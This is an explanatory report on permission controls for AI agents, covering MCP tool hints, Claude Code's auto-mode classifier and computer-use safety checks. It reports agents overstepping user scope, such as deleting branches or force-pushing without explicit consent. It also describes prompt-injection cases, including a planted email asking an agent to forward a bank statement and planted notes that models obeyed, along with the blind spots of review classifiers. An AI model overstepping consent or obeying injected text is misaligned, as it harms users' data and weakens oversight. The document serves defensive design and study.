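Stein had to infer what each tool does from its documentation. The Model Context Protocol instead lets the tool's developer, who already knows, declare it in four true-or-false hints, which were added in March 2025. The client, the program that runs the agent, can use the hints to decide which calls need a person's approval. The definitions and defaults below come from the protocol's schema, and the client behaviour comes from *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a March 2026 post on the protocol's blog.

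| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | What a client can do if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not change its environment | False | Skip the approval prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may destroy or overwrite things, not only add them | True | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
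| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with outside entities, as web search does | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

`destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` apply only to tools that aren't read-only. The four hints therefore define two classes of read-only tools and eight classes of other tools, ten in all.

A server might declare hints for three familiar tools as follows. The last column shows what a client should assume about a tool whose developer declared none.

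| Hint | Search email | Send email | Delete file | Undeclared tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | True | False | False | False |
| `destructiveHint` | No meaning | False | True | True |
| `idempotentHint` | No meaning | False | True | False |
| `openWorldHint` | True | True | False | True |

Some of these values are debatable. A developer could mark an email search as closed-world because it stays within one mailbox, but strangers write much of what a mailbox contains. The protocol's maintainers advise treating anything external as a possible source of untrusted content, which favours "true" for the open-world hint. Deleting a file is idempotent because a second call finds nothing left to delete, and Nuxt, a web framework with a toolkit for MCP servers, gives a delete tool the same four values. But if somebody saves a new file under the old name between the two calls, the second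 call deletes that file too, and the idempotent value is no longer accurate.

The `destructiveHint` for sending email is more worrying. Sending a message adds something and overwrites nothing, so "false" is accurate under the schema's definition, even though the sender can't take the message back. Waghmare and Sufi put sending content to outsiders in their least reversible class. A client that warned only about destructive tools would let an agent send any email to anyone without warning the user.

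A tool with no declared hints gets the riskiest value for each one. The client should assume that it changes things, may destroy them, does further damage if repeated and deals with the outside world. A calculator whose developer skipped the hints therefore counts as more dangerous than a file-deletion tool marked as safe to repeat and limited to one machine. If the client follows these defaults, a missing hint leads to an unnecessary prompt rather than lost data.

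The hints apply to a whole tool rather than to individual calls, so they can't distinguish internal email from external email. They also leave out much of what a client would need to recover from a failure. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of an agent that pays an invoice and receives no reply. If the payment went through, retrying would pay the invoice twice. `idempotentHint` can indicate whether a retry is safe, but no hint covers how to find out what happened the first time or how to undo it.

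### The dispute over trust

A server could declare a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, raised this problem while reviewing the original proposal. Spahr-Summers wrote that the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but that it was unclear how a client would use a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer went further, arguing that clients should ignore every hint from an untrusted server, along with the tool's display title.

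As a compromise, the protocol calls everything a hint and requires clients to distrust hints by default, but lets a client rely more on hints from a server it has reason to trust. The July 2026 revision keeps this arrangement. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) makes the hints optional and states that clients "MUST" treat them as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers, but it doesn't define a trusted server. According to the maintainers, most clients treat installing a server as trusting it. *Tools* also recommends, but doesn't require, that a person always be able to refuse a call.

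The defaults strengthen Hosmer's argument. They already describe the riskiest kind of tool, so `destructiveHint: true` adds no information. Only the values read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and closed-world add information, and each is a reason to be less careful. A client that follows the defaults and does not trust the server therefore has no use for any hint.

Many clients don't follow the defaults, though, and for them a warning from an untrusted server can still help. If the server marks a tool as destructive, a client that would otherwise have run it can ask the user first, and the user loses only a moment if the mark is wrong. The schema advises clients never to base decisions about tools on hints from untrusted servers. That seems slightly too strict, since a client could safely let such hints add confirmation prompts but never remove them.

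### Risk from combined tools

Accurate hints on each tool can still give a misleading picture of an agent that has several. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, listed three conditions that together let an attacker steal a user's data:

- The agent has access to private data.
- The agent reads untrusted content.
- The agent can communicate with the outside in a way that could carry the data.

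Searching email meets the first two conditions, since a mailbox holds private messages and strangers can write to it. Sending email meets the third. Suppose an attacker emails the user a prompt injection that tells the agent to find the latest bank statement and forward it. If the agent finds this message during an ordinary search, it may obey it. Although the server declared both tools accurately, a client that skips prompts for read-only tools and warns only about destructive ones would not interrupt the search or the forwarding. The only destructive tool of the three deletes files, and the attack doesn't use it.

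Of the four hints, `openWorldHint` is the closest to what a client needs here, but it doesn't distinguish a tool that brings in strangers' text from one that can send private data out, and none of the hints marks private data.

The tools in such an attack often come from different places. In one demonstration the maintainers describe, researchers combined a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool for running code on the user's machine. The calendar server's developer could not have declared this risk, because it depended on what else the user had connected. The maintainers therefore treat risk as a property of the session, meaning everything the agent can use during one piece of work.

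A client can respond by tracking whether the agent has read untrusted content. Once it has, the client treats the session as tainted and requires approval for any call that could send data out, while calls that only read continue without prompts. This works only if somebody has labelled which tools read untrusted content and which can send data out. The client also needs rules that refer to earlier calls, such as those AWS introduced with Dogwood.

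### Proposals for further hints

Several developers have proposed hints that would supply such labels. The maintainers counted five open proposals in March 2026 and published five tentative questions for judging any new hint:

1. What would a client do differently because of it?
2. Is it useful from a server the client doesn't trust? A display title is, but a read-only hint isn't.
3. Could a custom metadata field do the job? Such a field suits an organisation that runs both server and client, but other clients won't recognise it.
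4. Does it help a client reason about tools in combination?
5. Is it a hint or a contract? If its value depends on its being true, the maintainers would rather put it somewhere that can enforce it, such as the authorization system.

A strict reading of the fifth question would exclude `readOnlyHint`, because clients use it mainly to skip a confirmation prompt, which is dangerous if the hint is wrong. A hint for private data would pass more easily. Clients would use it to be more careful, so a wrong label would usually lead only to an extra confirmation prompt, and the hint would still be useful if some servers omitted it.

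One proposal, on trust and sensitivity, comes from Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI and responds to gaps the two companies found while running MCP in production. According to a summary in the discussion of *SEP-1862*, a related proposal by Morrow, it would attach hints to a tool's results as well as to requests. A single search could then return a public newsletter and a private contract with different labels, whereas a label on the search tool would have to cover both. The labels would persist as the agent used the data. SEP-1862 would let a client get hints for a specific call before making it, instead of hints for the tool in general. Under both proposals, the hints would still come from the server they describe, so the problem of trust would remain.

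None of this is part of the protocol yet. In April 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* listed four draft proposals under discussion. None of them appears in the protocol's index of accepted and final proposals, whose newest entry dates from October. The index does include other proposals from the same spring, so the delay seems specific to hints. The maintainers have deliberately kept the set of hints small. Their users also disagree. Developers of autonomous agents see prompts as friction and prefer to isolate the agent, while large companies want a richer vocabulary.

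### What servers declare

Estimates of how many tools lack hints range from 26% to more than 80%, mostly because researchers counted different servers.

*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) examined a random sample of 400 servers from the 7,258 in the official MCP registry that users install from npm and run on their own computers. Only 195 started. They offered 2,766 tools, of which 1,626 (58.8%) had no hints. Of these servers, 72 had hints on every tool and 122 had hints on none, so a few large servers have a lot of influence on the percentage. One server offered 300 tools, so its developer's choice could move the result by about 11 points. Counting servers instead of tools gives 63% without hints, with a 95% margin of error of about seven points either way.

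Trofimov and Novikov took a snapshot of the same registry on 27 July 2026 and asked every remote server in it for its list of tools. Just over half of the servers returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291. Only 26.0% of the tools had no hints, and 39.9% were marked as read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world.

One publisher accounts for much of the difference from Afsar's result. It ran 1,274 of the 4,838 responding servers and supplied 45.0% of the tools, and it set all four hints on every tool. Without it, the share of tools with no hints rises to 47.2%, and the share with the common combination falls from 39.9% to 7.3%. Excluding this publisher narrows the gap between the two studies from about 33 percentage points to about 12. The remaining gap probably reflects chance and the difference between remote servers and locally installed ones. The figures also imply that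 about 80% of this publisher's tools have the same combination, which suggests that it used a template rather than judging 35,000 tools separately.

Tools on popular servers aren't necessarily more likely to have hints. For *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) selected 100 GitHub servers by star count and found hints on only 325 of the servers' 1,856 tools. In a hand-picked set of 24 servers, however, Afsar found that 41.5% of tools lacked hints, a smaller share than in the random draw. Afsar attributes this to reference servers, which demonstrate the protocol and usually have hints.

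| Study | Servers | Tools | Tools without hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trofimov and Novikov | 4,838 remote servers | 98,291 | 26.0% |
| Trofimov and Novikov, without the largest publisher | 3,564 remote servers | 54,064 | 47.2% |
| Afsar | 195 local servers, drawn at random | 2,766 | 58.8% |
| Shi, Fu and colleagues | 100 popular servers | 1,856 | 82.5% |

In the July census, 65.8% of tools carried a `destructiveHint`, but most of these were read-only tools, for which the hint has no meaning. Only 12.9% of all tools carried the hint where it applied, and 3.1% were marked as destructive. Excluding the largest publisher barely changes these two figures.

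### Who asks before a destructive call

Missing hints would do little harm if clients followed the defaults and asked the user about every undeclared tool. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) examined whether anybody has to approve a destructive call. The client can ask the user before it forwards the call. The server can also ask the user through the client, which MCP calls elicitation, if the client supports it.

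The server-side sample of 1,000 code repositories from the official registry included the 200 with the most stars and 800 drawn at random from the rest. A program searched the code for tools that looked destructive. Two language models then classified 366 of these tools, and a third settled their disagreements. A tool counted as destructive if any call could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. This definition is broader than the schema's because it includes sending email. The models judged 269 tools destructive and sorted them by what the server does before acting.

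| Tier | What the server does | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Neither asks anybody nor declares the tool destructive | 70% |
| T1 | Declares the tool destructive but asks nobody | 20% |
| T2 | Requires a flag or token that the model can supply itself | 8.9% |
| T3 | Asks the user if the client supports it, and otherwise proceeds | 0.2% |
| T4 | Refuses unless a person has approved | 0.5% |

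An estimated 90% of destructive tools (95% interval 82% to 95%) are in T0 or T1, which involve no confirmation by the server. The split between T0 and T1 is much less certain, with an interval of 43% to 88% for T0 alone. To correct for tools that the search program had missed, Yao and colleagues examined 40 of the repositories in full and found that the program had missed 83% of the destructive tools in them. The estimates for all destructive tools depend heavily on those 40 repositories.

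The flags in T2 are a poor substitute for a person. The tests used a harmless notes server with a planted instruction to delete a note the user wanted to keep. When the tool required `confirm=true` and the planted text didn't mention it, the models set the flag anyway and deleted the note in 127 of 169 attempts. When the tool had only a destructive hint, they deleted it in all 180 attempts. All five models were low-cost, and one never tried to delete the note. Stronger models may resist more often, but neither the hint nor the flag brings in a person if a model does try.

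On the client side, the study covered 41 open-source products: 25 applications and 16 toolkits for building agents. By default, 32 of them (16 applications and all 16 toolkits) had no approval step. Seven asked for approval before ordinary calls, and one let a language model decide whether to ask. Only OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, used the hints to decide. A destructive hint like the one on Railway's server would make no difference in 39 of the 41, because seven ask anyway and 32 ignore it.

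Codex CLI asks the user for approval unless a tool is non-destructive and either read-only or closed-world. With accurate hints, it would ask before an agent sent an email, which is non-destructive but neither read-only nor closed-world. This rule would interrupt the theft of the bank statement, so even four coarse hints can be useful if a client considers them together.

Servers and clients tend to rely on each other to ask the user for confirmation. The instructions for a server that controls the mapping program QGIS say it skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves", but a server can't detect whether the client has asked. Of 168 tools that by default use elicitation (a request to the user, sent through the client) before a destructive action, 130 still run when the client can't relay the request.

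Yao and colleagues paired the 269 destructive tools with the 25 applications and found that 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced approval by default. Adding seven closed-source products, such as Claude Code and Cursor, lowers this to 47.5%, although the researchers had to judge those from their documentation. Both figures count every pair equally, regardless of how often the tool is called or how many people use the application.

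The study also estimated what would happen if clients or servers changed their behaviour. If every client supported elicitation, the unapproved share would fall only from 60.7% to 56.7%, because so few servers ask. If servers always refused when they got no answer through elicitation, no destructive call would run unapproved, but 71.0% of the pairs would end in a refusal. The most effective change would be for clients to ask about every tool that isn't declared read-only or non-destructive, as the defaults imply. The unapproved share would then fall to 5.4%.

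This change would lead to many more prompts. Among tools that looked destructive to the search program but weren't, the share of pairs in which somebody asks the user would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Server developers could reduce these prompts by accurately declaring which of their tools are harmless, and this incentive to supply hints is probably the best argument for having them.

The remaining 5.4% are tools that the models judged destructive but that their developers apparently declared read-only or non-destructive. This figure also gives a rough idea of how often hints are wrong, though some of these declarations may be correct under the schema, as "non-destructive" is for sending email. Including the tools the search program missed raises the figure to at least 10.6% across all 41 clients.

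The models' labels also contain some errors. Two people labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers, and agreed with the models on the tier for 58. On whether a tool was destructive, they agreed in 51 of the 56 cases they were sure about. The other five involved actions, such as renaming a project, that the models called destructive but the people considered reversible or harmless. Correcting for this would remove about 12% of the destructive tools and shift the shares of T1 and T2 among the tools the program found by about four points each. The sampling error is considerably larger.

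### Descriptions that don't match the code

An honest developer can still set a hint incorrectly, or change the code and forget to update the hint. The largest body of evidence on such mismatches concerns tools' written descriptions. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a checker that gives a language model a tool's description and its code. The checker prompts the model once to judge whether the two are consistent and again to judge whether they are inconsistent, then uses a third prompt to resolve any conflict between the answers. Among 19,200 tools on 2,214 servers written in Python, the checker found mismatches in 1,907 tools (9.93%). It found at least one mismatch on 35% of the servers.

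Many of these mismatches don't make a tool more dangerous. In the most common kind, 35.4% of the cases, the description mentions something the code can't do. The mismatches most likely to make a hint wrong are undeclared side effects, such as changing stored data or sending information elsewhere. They make up 24.8% of the cases, or about 2.5% of all the tools. In the paper's example, a tool described as only looking up the weather also stores the user's query and sends it to an analytics service. A developer or reviewer who relied on the description would declare the tool read-only.

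The true share of mismatches is probably somewhat higher than the 11.2% the checker reported. People checked 400 of its results, half labelled consistent and half inconsistent. The checker had found 97.5% of the real mismatches in this sample, but it had missed five among the 200 tools it labelled consistent, and such tools are far more common in the full dataset. At the same error rate, it would have missed about 380 mismatches among the roughly 15,100 tools it labelled consistent. It would then have found about 83% of the real mismatches, and about 13% of the tools it could check would have one. Because this estimate is based on only five errors, the size of the difference is less certain than its direction.

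### Using hints in a policy

A company that runs its own servers can check each hint against the code and correct any that are wrong. It can then reasonably skip the confirmation prompt for tools marked read-only, as long as somebody repeats the check when the code changes.

For servers from elsewhere, hints are more suitable as a first draft of the risk classes. The operator can review and correct them, then store the result in the client's own policy, where the server can't alter it. The stored entry should identify the server as well as the tool, because two servers can both have a tool called `search`, and MCP doesn't guarantee that the names servers give themselves are unique. The entry also needs an expiry or a new review when the tool changes. A server may change its list of tools at any time, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog for July adds a requirement to indicate how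 long a client can keep a copy of the list.

No hint can stop a call, and the maintainers recommend network controls or an isolated environment for anything that needs a guarantee. Removing a tool or narrowing the agent's credential also works. GitHub's MCP server has a read-only mode for a similar purpose, and about 17% of its users turn it on. These measures are practical when each tool does one thing. An accurate hint for a tool that runs shell commands would always have to give the riskiest value, even for a command that only lists files. To show fewer prompts, a client has to classify each command itself, as Claude Code does.

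## Claude Code: classifying shell commands by effect

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does much of its work through a shell, a program that runs typed commands. It has a single tool for this, `Bash`, with which the agent can run a project's tests, install software, publish code, delete a directory or call a cloud host's API, as the agent at PocketOS did. One rule for the whole tool is therefore of little use, because it either permits almost everything or leaves the agent able to edit code but not test it.

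### Naming commands by their text

Unlike a click on a screen, a shell command contains text that a rule can match. Claude Code users can write rules of the form `Bash(pattern)`, where an asterisk stands for any text.

| Rule | Commands it matches |
|---|---|
| `Bash(npm test)` | One exact command, which runs the project's test suite |
| `Bash(git log *)` | Commands that show the project's history |
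| `Bash(git *)` | Every Git command |
| `Bash(python *)` | Any program written in Python |
| `Bash(*)` | Everything |

`Bash(npm test)` names an action that a person can recognise and judge, whereas `Bash(python *)` names only a programming language. A Python program can delete files, read passwords or start other commands, so allowing all Python is almost the same as allowing the whole shell.

Users put each command pattern on an allow, ask or deny list. Claude Code checks the deny list first, then the ask list, then the allow list, so it blocks a command that matches a deny pattern even if a more specific pattern allows it. If the agent chains several commands, each needs permission.

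Patterns can match too much or too little. A user might allow `Bash(git push *)` so that the agent can publish its work, but the pattern also allows commands that delete a branch (a separate line of work) from the server. Anthropic gives the example of `Bash(curl http://github.com/ *)`, which a user might write to limit downloads to GitHub, but which doesn't match addresses that begin with `https`. Anthropic calls patterns that try to constrain arguments "fragile", and says a deny rule for a program "isn't a security boundary" around it.

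Many of the rules developers care about have no matching deny pattern. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) examines 481 public CLAUDE.md files, where developers write instructions for Claude Code in ordinary prose. There is a deny pattern for "Never run npm publish" but not for "Never put customer secrets in logs", because somebody has to judge what counts as a secret. A language model picked out 870 security rules, and Yan estimates that 4% to 16% of such rules had a matching built-in control, depending on how close the match had to be. The search missed about a third of the security rules in the files, so the estimate covers only the kind it could find.

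### How the lists became so broad

Narrow patterns are also tedious to write. In *Stop asking me* (2026), a developer describes building templates with more than 80 patterns and spending a week adjusting colons, spaces and wildcards. The permission prompts continued, and the developer replaced the patterns with a broad allowance.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for the shell by June 2026. Of all active users, 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters (programs that run code in a language such as Python), which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent in practice to allowing every command. Almost everyone who wrote a rule therefore wrote a very broad one.

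Users who kept the prompts approved 97% of them. That doesn't prove carelessness, since most prompts concern harmless commands. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, so they were willing to refuse a proposal when it described what the agent would do.

### Three tiers

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. It is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal on every plan. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers:

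1. **Tools that cannot change state.** The agent can read and search files without review. Commands that match the user's own narrow allow rules also run.
2. **Edits inside the project.** These run without review too, because the user can inspect them afterwards through version control.
3. **Everything else.** Shell commands, web requests, tools from outside services and changes to files elsewhere go to the classifier.

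The first two tiers are a short fixed list, and the third is a default rule that sends any call not on the list to a classifier model for review, rather than allowing or denying it outright. Auto mode suspends broad rules such as `Bash(python *)` because they would let the riskiest commands skip this review. Narrow rules stay in force, but Anthropic warns that one may permit an argument its author didn't foresee, and offers a setting that sends nearly every shell command to the classifier.

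Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge an action by its real-world effect rather than by how the command looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier must evaluate what the script does. It also judges each call separately, so in principle it can treat an email to a colleague differently from an email to a stranger, a distinction that a hint declared by an MCP server can't make.

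In Anthropic's March design, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Omitting the explanations prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action, and omitting the results keeps most prompt injections out of the classifier's input. However, the classifier can't always tell where a target came from. If the agent cancels job `abc123` and the user never mentioned that job, the agent may have found the ID in a list or made it up.

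The review has two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that errs towards blocking, but most actions pass it. The classifier reasons at length only about the actions that fail.

### Block rules, exceptions and the trust boundary

The classifier works from rules written in prose. In March the default set had more than 20 block rules in four groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Destroy or exfiltrate | Overwriting a project's history, mass-deleting cloud storage, sending internal data outside |
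| Degrade security | Disabling logs, installing login keys that persist, changing the agent's own permissions |
| Cross trust boundaries | Running code from an outside repository, searching credential stores for usable tokens |
| Bypass review or affect others | Pushing directly to the main branch, deploying to production, changing jobs the agent didn't create |

Nearly all of these describe effects, so they also cover commands that nobody thought to list. The allow exceptions then exempt harmless actions that match a block rule, such as installing packages the project already declares or pushing to the branch the agent is working on.

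Several rules depend on what counts as "outside", which users define. By default, the classifier trusts only the current repository and the servers it was already connected to. A company can add its other repositories, storage and internal domains, and Anthropic suggests describing them as one would to a new engineer. Trusting a destination lets the agent send data there but doesn't let it delete anything.

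Some blocks are absolute, including the default rule against sending data out. A user who wants to take an action blocked this way has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. An exception or an explicit request can override other blocks. Anthropic interprets "explicit" strictly. Asking the agent to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the server's copy of the work, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does.

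### "Clean up old branches"

In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them.

Under auto mode, the agent can list the branches because that only reads. The deletion is neither a read nor an edit to a project file, so it goes to the classifier unless one of the user's own rules already allows or denies it. It matches a block rule because it would destroy shared work that the agent didn't create, and none of the default exceptions described above covers it. A specific request from the user could still allow it, but the user mentioned old branches without naming the server or any particular branch, and may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The classifier should therefore block the deletion and return a reason,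 and the agent can then look for a safer way or ask the user.

If the user answers, "Delete `login-test` and `old-menu` on the server," the message can clear the block because it names the action and its targets. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, it clears the block only for that deletion, unless the user says the approval is standing.

No list of commands could produce these two decisions, because the command might be identical both times and the right decision also depends on what the user asked for. Even an inventory that named every distinct command separately would fail the test of fineness here.

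### Misses about consent

Anthropic published its first results for auto mode in March. Auto mode wrongly blocked about 40 (0.4%) of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached.

The second figure is based on so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed.

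The second stage of review accounts for much of the miss rate. The quick check alone would have missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions, but it would have blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls, about 850 calls instead of 40. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer interruptions. This is defensible for a product whose users would otherwise turn the checks off, as they did in a quarter of interactive sessions, but a company with more to lose might choose differently.

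In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the dangerous action, such as a force-push or a deletion, but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission for it. In one example, the user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of changes that a developer proposes for a project). A force-push is one way to do that, but the phrase doesn't mention one, and the user may not have expected the agent to overwrite anything. The classifier also sometimes treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no version that fixed this without drawbacks that outweighed the benefit.

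A permission prompt shows the user the action they are approving. Auto mode usually doesn't show a prompt, so the classifier has to infer from casual remarks what the user has agreed to. Anthropic's original announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that risky actions might get through when the user's intent was ambiguous.

An independent test in November supports this diagnosis. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents on 128 tasks, such as deleting old files or cancelling jobs. The tasks came from a deliberately ambiguous benchmark that *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) created to stress-test auto mode. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of the 24 actions that exceeded the permitted scope (54%) and blocked 19 of the 52 within it (37%). Stricter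 settings wouldn't have solved this, because the classifier was already blocking a lot of legitimate work.

The main cause was missing information. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user might ask the agent to remove old files without saying that they meant only their own. Calling an approval a mistake is a little harsh when nobody had stated the rule, although Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat whatever the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised.

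Yang and colleagues then added one statement of scope to each request, for example that the agent may delete only Alex's login-component files in the development environment. On the same recorded actions, Claude Code's misses fell from 67% to 8% and its wrongful blocks from 42% to 2%. When all three agents repeated the tasks with these statements, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The statements came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a busy user's instructions often won't be.

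### Effects that the command doesn't reveal

A command's effect can be unclear even when the user's intent is clear. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, which normally deletes temporary files. Each project defines what "clean" does, so the same command can delete source code in another project. A reviewer that reads only the command can't tell which it will do.

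Wu and colleagues built a system that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, then shows a reviewing model what changed. They compared this with asking the same model to predict the changes from the command and the files it refers to. Serious harm was rare with both methods, occurring in 7.8% of dangerous tasks with observed effects and 3.9% with predicted ones. But the model blocked commands in 61.8% of harmless tasks when it had to predict the effects, compared with 1.0% when it could observe them. One limitation is that the system has to cut off the network during the trial run, because deleting the copy can't take back a message that has left the machine.

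In auto mode, Claude Code now checks for unsaved work before running a command that could discard it, and tells the classifier what it finds. It also checks whether the destination of a push is public or private, because a push that would be routine to a private destination can leak information to a public one.

### Testers and the classifier

For its August announcement, Anthropic compared the classifier with people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment and approved or refused Claude Code's prompts. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed. The classifier judged the same commands.

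The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic's figures for the disagreements are enough to calculate the rest.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If a tester and the classifier had both reviewed each command, they would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier alone. Fatigue explains part of the testers' poor result. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

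The comparison has several limits besides Anthropic's interest in the outcome. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a mistake, and people are probably more careful with their own data. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas the classifier is known to struggle with actions the user may or may not have wanted. An 89% catch rate on obvious dangers is weak evidence of how well it handles requests like "clean up the PR". The experiment also didn't count how often either side blocked a harmless command.

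People can do much better in other conditions. In Yan's experiment, the people who judged every action blocked about 60% of the overreach, about six percentage points more than in a third group, where a model reviewed the actions, though a gap that size could be chance. Yan's participants judged a short series of actions described in everyday terms, many of them overreach. Anthropic's testers had to notice one bad shell command among dozens of good ones while trying to do something else. The testers' situation is much closer to how developers use a coding agent, so the 13.6% is probably a fair reason for concern about routine prompts, but it doesn't measure how well people judge an action when they have reason to look.

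Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each one for harm. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a production-level harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

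### Coverage and the loss of a fixed list

A list of patterns gives the same answer every time, and anyone can read it to work out what the agent may do. The classifier's answers can vary, and nobody can work out what it will allow by reading it. In three rounds of review by Yang and colleagues, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions. Willison objected to auto mode for these reasons when it appeared. He preferred a sandbox, an isolated environment that deterministically restricts files and network connections.

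A single command prints all of the classifier's rules, and a blocked action usually comes with the name of the rule it matched. But an auditor can't tell from the rules alone whether a particular command would have run, because that also depends on the conversation. The default rules also change over time. In March they blocked pushing directly to a project's main branch, but by November they allowed it, subject to checks on the content. Users who keep the defaults receive such changes automatically.

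Restrictions that users state during a session can also be lost. If a user tells the agent "don't push", the classifier treats this as a block, but it relies on rereading the conversation each time. Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, and if that removes the message, the block no longer applies. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

For most users the loss is small, because the lists they gave up were hardly informative. An auditor who finds `Bash(python *)` on an allow list learns only that the agent could do almost anything. Replacing that rule with a reviewer that misses some overreach is a clear improvement. The few users who maintain a narrow list lose more. A nightly job that only runs tests and formats code needs perhaps five commands, and Claude Code has a separate mode for this that refuses whatever would otherwise need approval. For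 such a job, default-deny causes little inconvenience, and the list accurately reflects what the agent can do.

Most work falls between these extremes. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about satisfied customers, describes companies that combine the methods. Engineers at the self-driving company Nuro deny the most dangerous commands outright, such as recursive deletes, and leave the rest to the classifier. A manager at Garner Health has configured the classifier not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto goes back to checking each call by hand when working on production systems. In each case, someone picked out a few actions they could name in advance and did not let the classifier decide on them.

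A deny pattern matches only the text of a command, so the firmest limits belong outside the agent. For example, the server that hosts a repository can refuse every force-push to the main branch.

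## Browser and computer-use agents: when the action is a click

Unlike a shell command, which contains text that a rule can match, a click contains only a position on the screen. A computer-use agent works in a loop in which the model receives a screenshot and returns an action, and a program carries out the action and sends back a new screenshot. OpenAI's computer tool for developers lets the model request nine actions: click, double-click, drag, move, scroll, press a key, type, wait and take a screenshot. Google gives Gemini 20 predefined actions for a browser, 17 for a desktop and 10 for an Android phone, many of them variants such as a triple click.

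These inventories are short and complete, because the agent can act on the screen only through the listed actions. They also reveal very little about what the agent might do, since a person can do almost anything on a computer with the same few movements.

### One click, three decisions

Suppose an agent clicks the same point on three different screens. Google's coordinates run from 0 to 999 on each axis, so each call might be `click` with x = 450 and y = 120.

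| What is at that point | What the click does | Decision an operator might want |
|---|---|---|
| A menu icon | Opens a menu | Allow |
| "Place order" | Buys the contents of a cart | Ask |
| "Delete account" | Deletes the user's account | Deny |

The three calls share a name but need different decisions, so "click" is too coarse a category. A condition on the arguments was enough for the refund tool, but it doesn't help here because the coordinates are also identical. Google adds an `intent` argument in which the model explains the step, such as "Click the search box to type the destination." This would distinguish the three calls if the model described them accurately, but the model could describe the deletion as opening a menu.

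Google lets developers remove actions from the list, but removing `click` stops the agent from opening the menu as well as from deleting anything. The agent might still be able to delete things, because most buttons also work from the keyboard and the `type` action has an option to press Enter. Google and OpenAI therefore keep the interface actions and add a second set of names for the actions' effects.

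### Google's safety decision

Gemini may return an action with a safety decision from a separate internal system, which classifies the action as allowed, needing confirmation or blocked. Seven policy categories guide the system: financial transactions, changes to sensitive records, communication, account creation, changes to data in general, privacy and cookie consent, and legal agreements. The developer's program has to show the confirmation prompt and stop if the user refuses.

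Developers can turn categories off. In Google's example, an agent that archives old logs runs with the general data category disabled. That category also covers sharing data and deleting storage, so the developer loses protection against those actions too, although Google warns that the system may still ask for confirmation. A separate category for moving files would let the developer keep that protection.

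Google also publishes sample instructions for the model, with a longer list of steps that need confirmation, including logging in, downloading files, sending messages and solving a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out bots). The agent does the preparation before asking for confirmation. For a payment, it enters the recipient and the amount, then stops before clicking "Send", so the user can review a completed form rather than a plan.

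The sample is default-allow, so the agent's default is to "Actuate", or go ahead, with anything not on the list. None of the listed categories mentions deleting an account, so an agent that followed the sample literally would ask before logging in to a shop but not before deleting the user's account there. The separate safety system might still catch the deletion, but a developer who copies the sample should add account deletion to the list.

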